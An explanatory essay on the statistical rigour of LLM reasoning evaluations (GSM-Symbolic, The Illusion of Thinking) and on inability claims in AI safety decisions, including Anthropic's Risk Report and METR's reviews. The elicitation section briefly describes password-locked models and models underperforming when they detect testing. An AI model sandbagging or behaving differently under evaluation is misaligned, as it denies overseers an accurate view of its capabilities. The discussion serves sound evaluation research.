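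Most models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-27b-it fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and phi-2 from 53.0% to 41.4%. Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores fell further when the researchers made the problems longer, and most of all when they added details that did not affect the answer. With these details, GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%. In one problem, someone picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models of the time were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data.

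The paper states that every model did worse on problems with new names and numbers, but its own table shows 22 drops and three rises. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models, dropped by only 0.1 points. The table also seems to contain copying errors. In five cases, a base model and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new problems.

Their significance test had a more basic flaw, because it treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. Its average on the new versions, 82.1%, is inside that interval. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* made this criticism and argued that much of the variation between the 50 sets was due to chance.

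Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the critics had the wrong model of reasoning. They argued that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so chance should play almost no part. They conceded that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions. Their standard requires near-perfect accuracy, so a model that chose the right steps but sometimes made arithmetic mistakes would not meet it.

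They did check whether such slips could explain the drops. Of the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. This small difference can add up because one problem can need several equations. If a problem needs four, and any error spoils the answer, those rates imply success on 95.7% and 93.4% of problems, a drop of 2.3 points with no change in reasoning. When another team re-ran the model, its total drop was 3.4 points.

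### The re-evaluation

That team's paper, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, appeared in 2026 and covers 20 of the 25 models, all with open weights. It repeats the main experiment and analyses each language model separately, using the earlier mixed-model equation with one added term, bv:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β + bv + u

As before, β is the language model's ability and u is higher for easier problems. An original problem and its 50 new versions share one value of u. Since v is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version, b is the effect of the new names and numbers. For Phi-3.5-mini, eᵇ was 0.33, so its odds of solving a new version were about a third of its odds of solving the original from the same template.

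To estimate the error in b, the team bootstrapped the 100 templates, refitting the equation 2,000 times for each model. For example, if b was above zero in 1.2% of the refits, the two-sided p-value was 0.024. Eight models had significant drops.

| Model | Originals | New versions | p-value | p-value after allowing for larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
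| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.239 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.207 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.133 |

After Holm's correction for testing 20 models, only phi-2's drop was still significant.

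The last column deals with the larger numbers in the new problems, a difference that Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered unimportant. In one original problem, a child has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, for a total of 62 toys. One new version changes the three known counts to 71, 47 and 30, and the total to 238. A post in ICLR Blogposts had already noted that the template for this problem could not produce the original, because its ranges for the total and the number of balls start too high. Using a separate test of addition, the post estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points and Llama3-8b-instruct's by only 0.8.

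The re-evaluation measures the size of the numbers by adding up their base-10 logarithms, so each extra digit adds about 1. The original toy problem scores 5.1 and the new version 7.4. With this measure in the equation, four of the eight drops were no longer significant.

The team also tried four other prompts on the eight models. Every prompt began with eight worked examples, and the team changed how those examples presented their solutions:

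| Prompt | How the worked examples present a solution |
|---|---|
| Simple language | The same steps in different words, without "Let's think step by step" |
| Structured language | Separate headings for the given facts, the quantity to find and the solution |
| Simple code | A short Python program, which a computer then runs |
| Structured code | A program with the same three parts as the structured language prompt |

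Five of the eight models had no significant drop with any of these prompts. phi-2 still had a significant drop with both language prompts but not with either code prompt. Since the computer does the arithmetic when a model writes code, phi-2's main weakness was probably calculation. gemma-2b's drop persisted with the simple language prompt but not with the structured one, so it may have had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which object. The team acknowledges that these explanations are guesses based on the models' answers, but they are narrower than a general inability to reason.

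### Testing the re-evaluation

The re-evaluation needs the same scrutiny as the original. Twelve of its 20 models showed no significant change in score, but this is weak evidence that they were unaffected. The p-values imply that a typical model's drop had a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, so a true drop of 5 points would be significant only about 30% of the time. Testing 50 versions of each problem doesn't solve this, because there are still only 100 templates. Even for gemma-7b, whose score barely changed (48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new versions), the confidence interval runs from about half the original odds of success to 1.7 times those odds.

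The direction of the results suggests a real effect, since 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions. Only Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored higher, by 2.5 points. The average drop was 5.3 points. If the models' results were independent and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 19 would fall about twice in 100,000 tries. But the models all answered versions of the same 100 problems, so a peculiarity of those problems could lower many scores at once.

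A pooled test would estimate the average drop across all 20 models and allow for the correlation between their drops. The re-evaluation does not include one, and the result would depend on how strong that correlation was. If each drop has a standard error of 3.5 points and any two have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the p-value is about 0.04. At a correlation of 0.9, the p-value is about 0.11. The team could settle this by resampling templates for all the models together. Holm's correction instead identifies which individual models have a drop that chance can't easily explain.

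The analysis of causes has a similar weakness. Adjusting for larger numbers raised gemma-2b's p-value from 0.030 to 0.081 but barely changed the estimated effect. The model's odds of a correct answer on the new versions were 0.42 times its odds on the originals before the adjustment and 0.49 times afterwards, so the adjustment doesn't show that larger numbers caused most of the drop. For Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, which is better evidence that larger numbers mattered.

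The new prompts probably helped less than the results suggest, because the team tried them only on the eight models with significant drops, and models chosen for large drops tend to show smaller ones on a retest. With the structured language prompt, Meta-Llama-3-8B often returned nothing and solved only 16% of the original problems, down from 55%. Its score then had much less room to drop, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence about why its score fell with the first prompt.

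These models probably did somewhat worse on the new versions. Gemma2-27b-it still solved about 88% of the new problems in both studies, which it could not have done just by reciting the original answers. Some of its success on the originals may have come from memory, and its reasoning may have been unreliable, but a drop of a few points doesn't show that it couldn't reason.

GPT-4o's 32-point drop on problems with irrelevant details is stronger evidence of a weakness, because it is too large to be chance and the re-evaluation left those problems out. But some of the details may not look irrelevant. One problem asks what a customer should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". A careful reader might wonder why the problem mentions inflation if it doesn't matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models with an imagined pupil but report no results from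 real ones. If capable pupils also made many of these mistakes, the mistakes would not be evidence that the models could not reason.

All 20 models in the re-evaluation are small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and none is recent, so neither their drops nor the doubts about those drops show what current models can do. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions to open mathematical problems, described earlier, are much better evidence of that.

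### The Illusion of Thinking

Another disputed claim came from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, also at Apple, tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four kinds of puzzle. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, this happened at about the same size even when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle. The researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning.

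A reply by Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In one puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that the larger Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could write. When he asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one.

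These objections explain only some of the failures. Models also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. At the earlier rate of about 12 tokens per move, 13 disks need about 98,000 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000. But the models were already failing at around ten disks, which need only about 12,000 tokens. Lawsen's test also has a weakness, because a model could have memorised the Hanoi program, a standard textbook exercise.

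Small errors could account for some of the remaining failures. A model that knows the method and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete 8 disks (255 moves) 77% of the time, 10 disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and 12 disks (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. A small, constant error rate could therefore produce a sudden collapse in the score. An evaluator could test this explanation by starting the model from positions halfway through the puzzle and checking how often its next move is correct.

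### What zero successes rule out

If a model fails all n attempts at a fair task, its success rate could still be above zero. The upper limit on that rate, at 95% confidence, is the value p at which n failures in a row would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For more than about 30 attempts, p is close to 3/n.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still open |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
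| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, an upper limit of about 5% on its success rate may be low enough for someone deciding whether to use it at work, but not for someone worried about misuse. A model with a 1% success rate would fail 60 times in a row 55% of the time. An attacker who could make 1,000 attempts with that model, and could tell which ones had worked, would expect about ten successes.

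The attempts also have to be independent. If an evaluator tries six tasks ten times each, and the model always fails or always succeeds at a given task, the sixty attempts count as only six. If the model fails them all, it might still be able to do up to 39% of such tasks.

### How weak elicitation undermines the bound

The bound applies only to the model as the evaluator tested it. If the evaluator put little effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and training to bring out a model's best performance, the same model might succeed often for someone who tried harder. In the GSM-Symbolic re-evaluation, for example, gemma-7b-it solved 31% of the original problems with the original prompt and 47% when prompted to write simple programs.

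More attempts do not fix weak elicitation. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain ability, and a 20% chance that the evaluator's methods would miss the ability if it were there. If the model fails every attempt, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 17% (0.1/0.6). Another thousand attempts with the same methods would leave that chance at 17%, because methods that miss the ability would miss it every time.

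To estimate how often their methods miss an ability, evaluators can train copies of a model to fail a task unless the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without the password. This is a useful positive control, but a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to recover than one that nobody has yet found a way to use. A model may also do worse than it could if it detects that it is being tested.

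The amount of elicitation needed depends on the claim. Ordinary prompts are enough to test whether a model will help ordinary users with a task. To claim that nobody could use it for a cyberattack, a developer needs to try at least as hard as a capable attacker would. If attackers can download the model's weights, they can also train it further, so the test should include training on similar tasks.

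### Inability claims in safety decisions

Developers now rely on claims that a model cannot do something when they assess whether it could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers the danger from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Its first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills a model would need to do harm unnoticed. The company lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

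METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the company's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was not an independent test of the models.

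If a model is thought to be safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, the argument has to be made again for each stronger model. Evidence that one model lacked an ability gives little reason to think its successor will lack it too, whereas a safeguard that worked on one model might also work on the next.

Tests can also stop supporting a claim of inability as models improve. The *Risk Report* separately assesses whether AI could automate AI research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, the company's best task-based tests for this have saturated. Passing nearly every task in a test does not show that a model can automate research, but it means the test can no longer support a claim that the model cannot.

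METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned survey evidence in Anthropic's previous report, because METR had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys in its own research. METR also objected that AI might substantially speed up research before it could fully automate that work. Evidence against full automation would not rule out the danger from such a speedup.

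For the August report, METR had access to extensive non-public data on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

When a developer promises extra safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, the choice of null hypothesis can determine whether the developer adds them. Suppose the threshold is success at half of a certain kind of dangerous task, and the model succeeds at 26 of 60. If the null hypothesis is that the model is below the threshold, the developer cannot reject it and carries on as before. If the null is that the model has reached the threshold, the developer cannot reject that either, because a model with a true success rate of 50%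 would succeed at 26 or fewer about 18% of the time. It would succeed at 20 or fewer less than 1% of the time, so with 20 successes the developer could reasonably say that the model was below the threshold under the conditions tested. A developer who wants to avoid missing a dangerous ability should use the second null and add the safeguards whenever the test fails to reject it.
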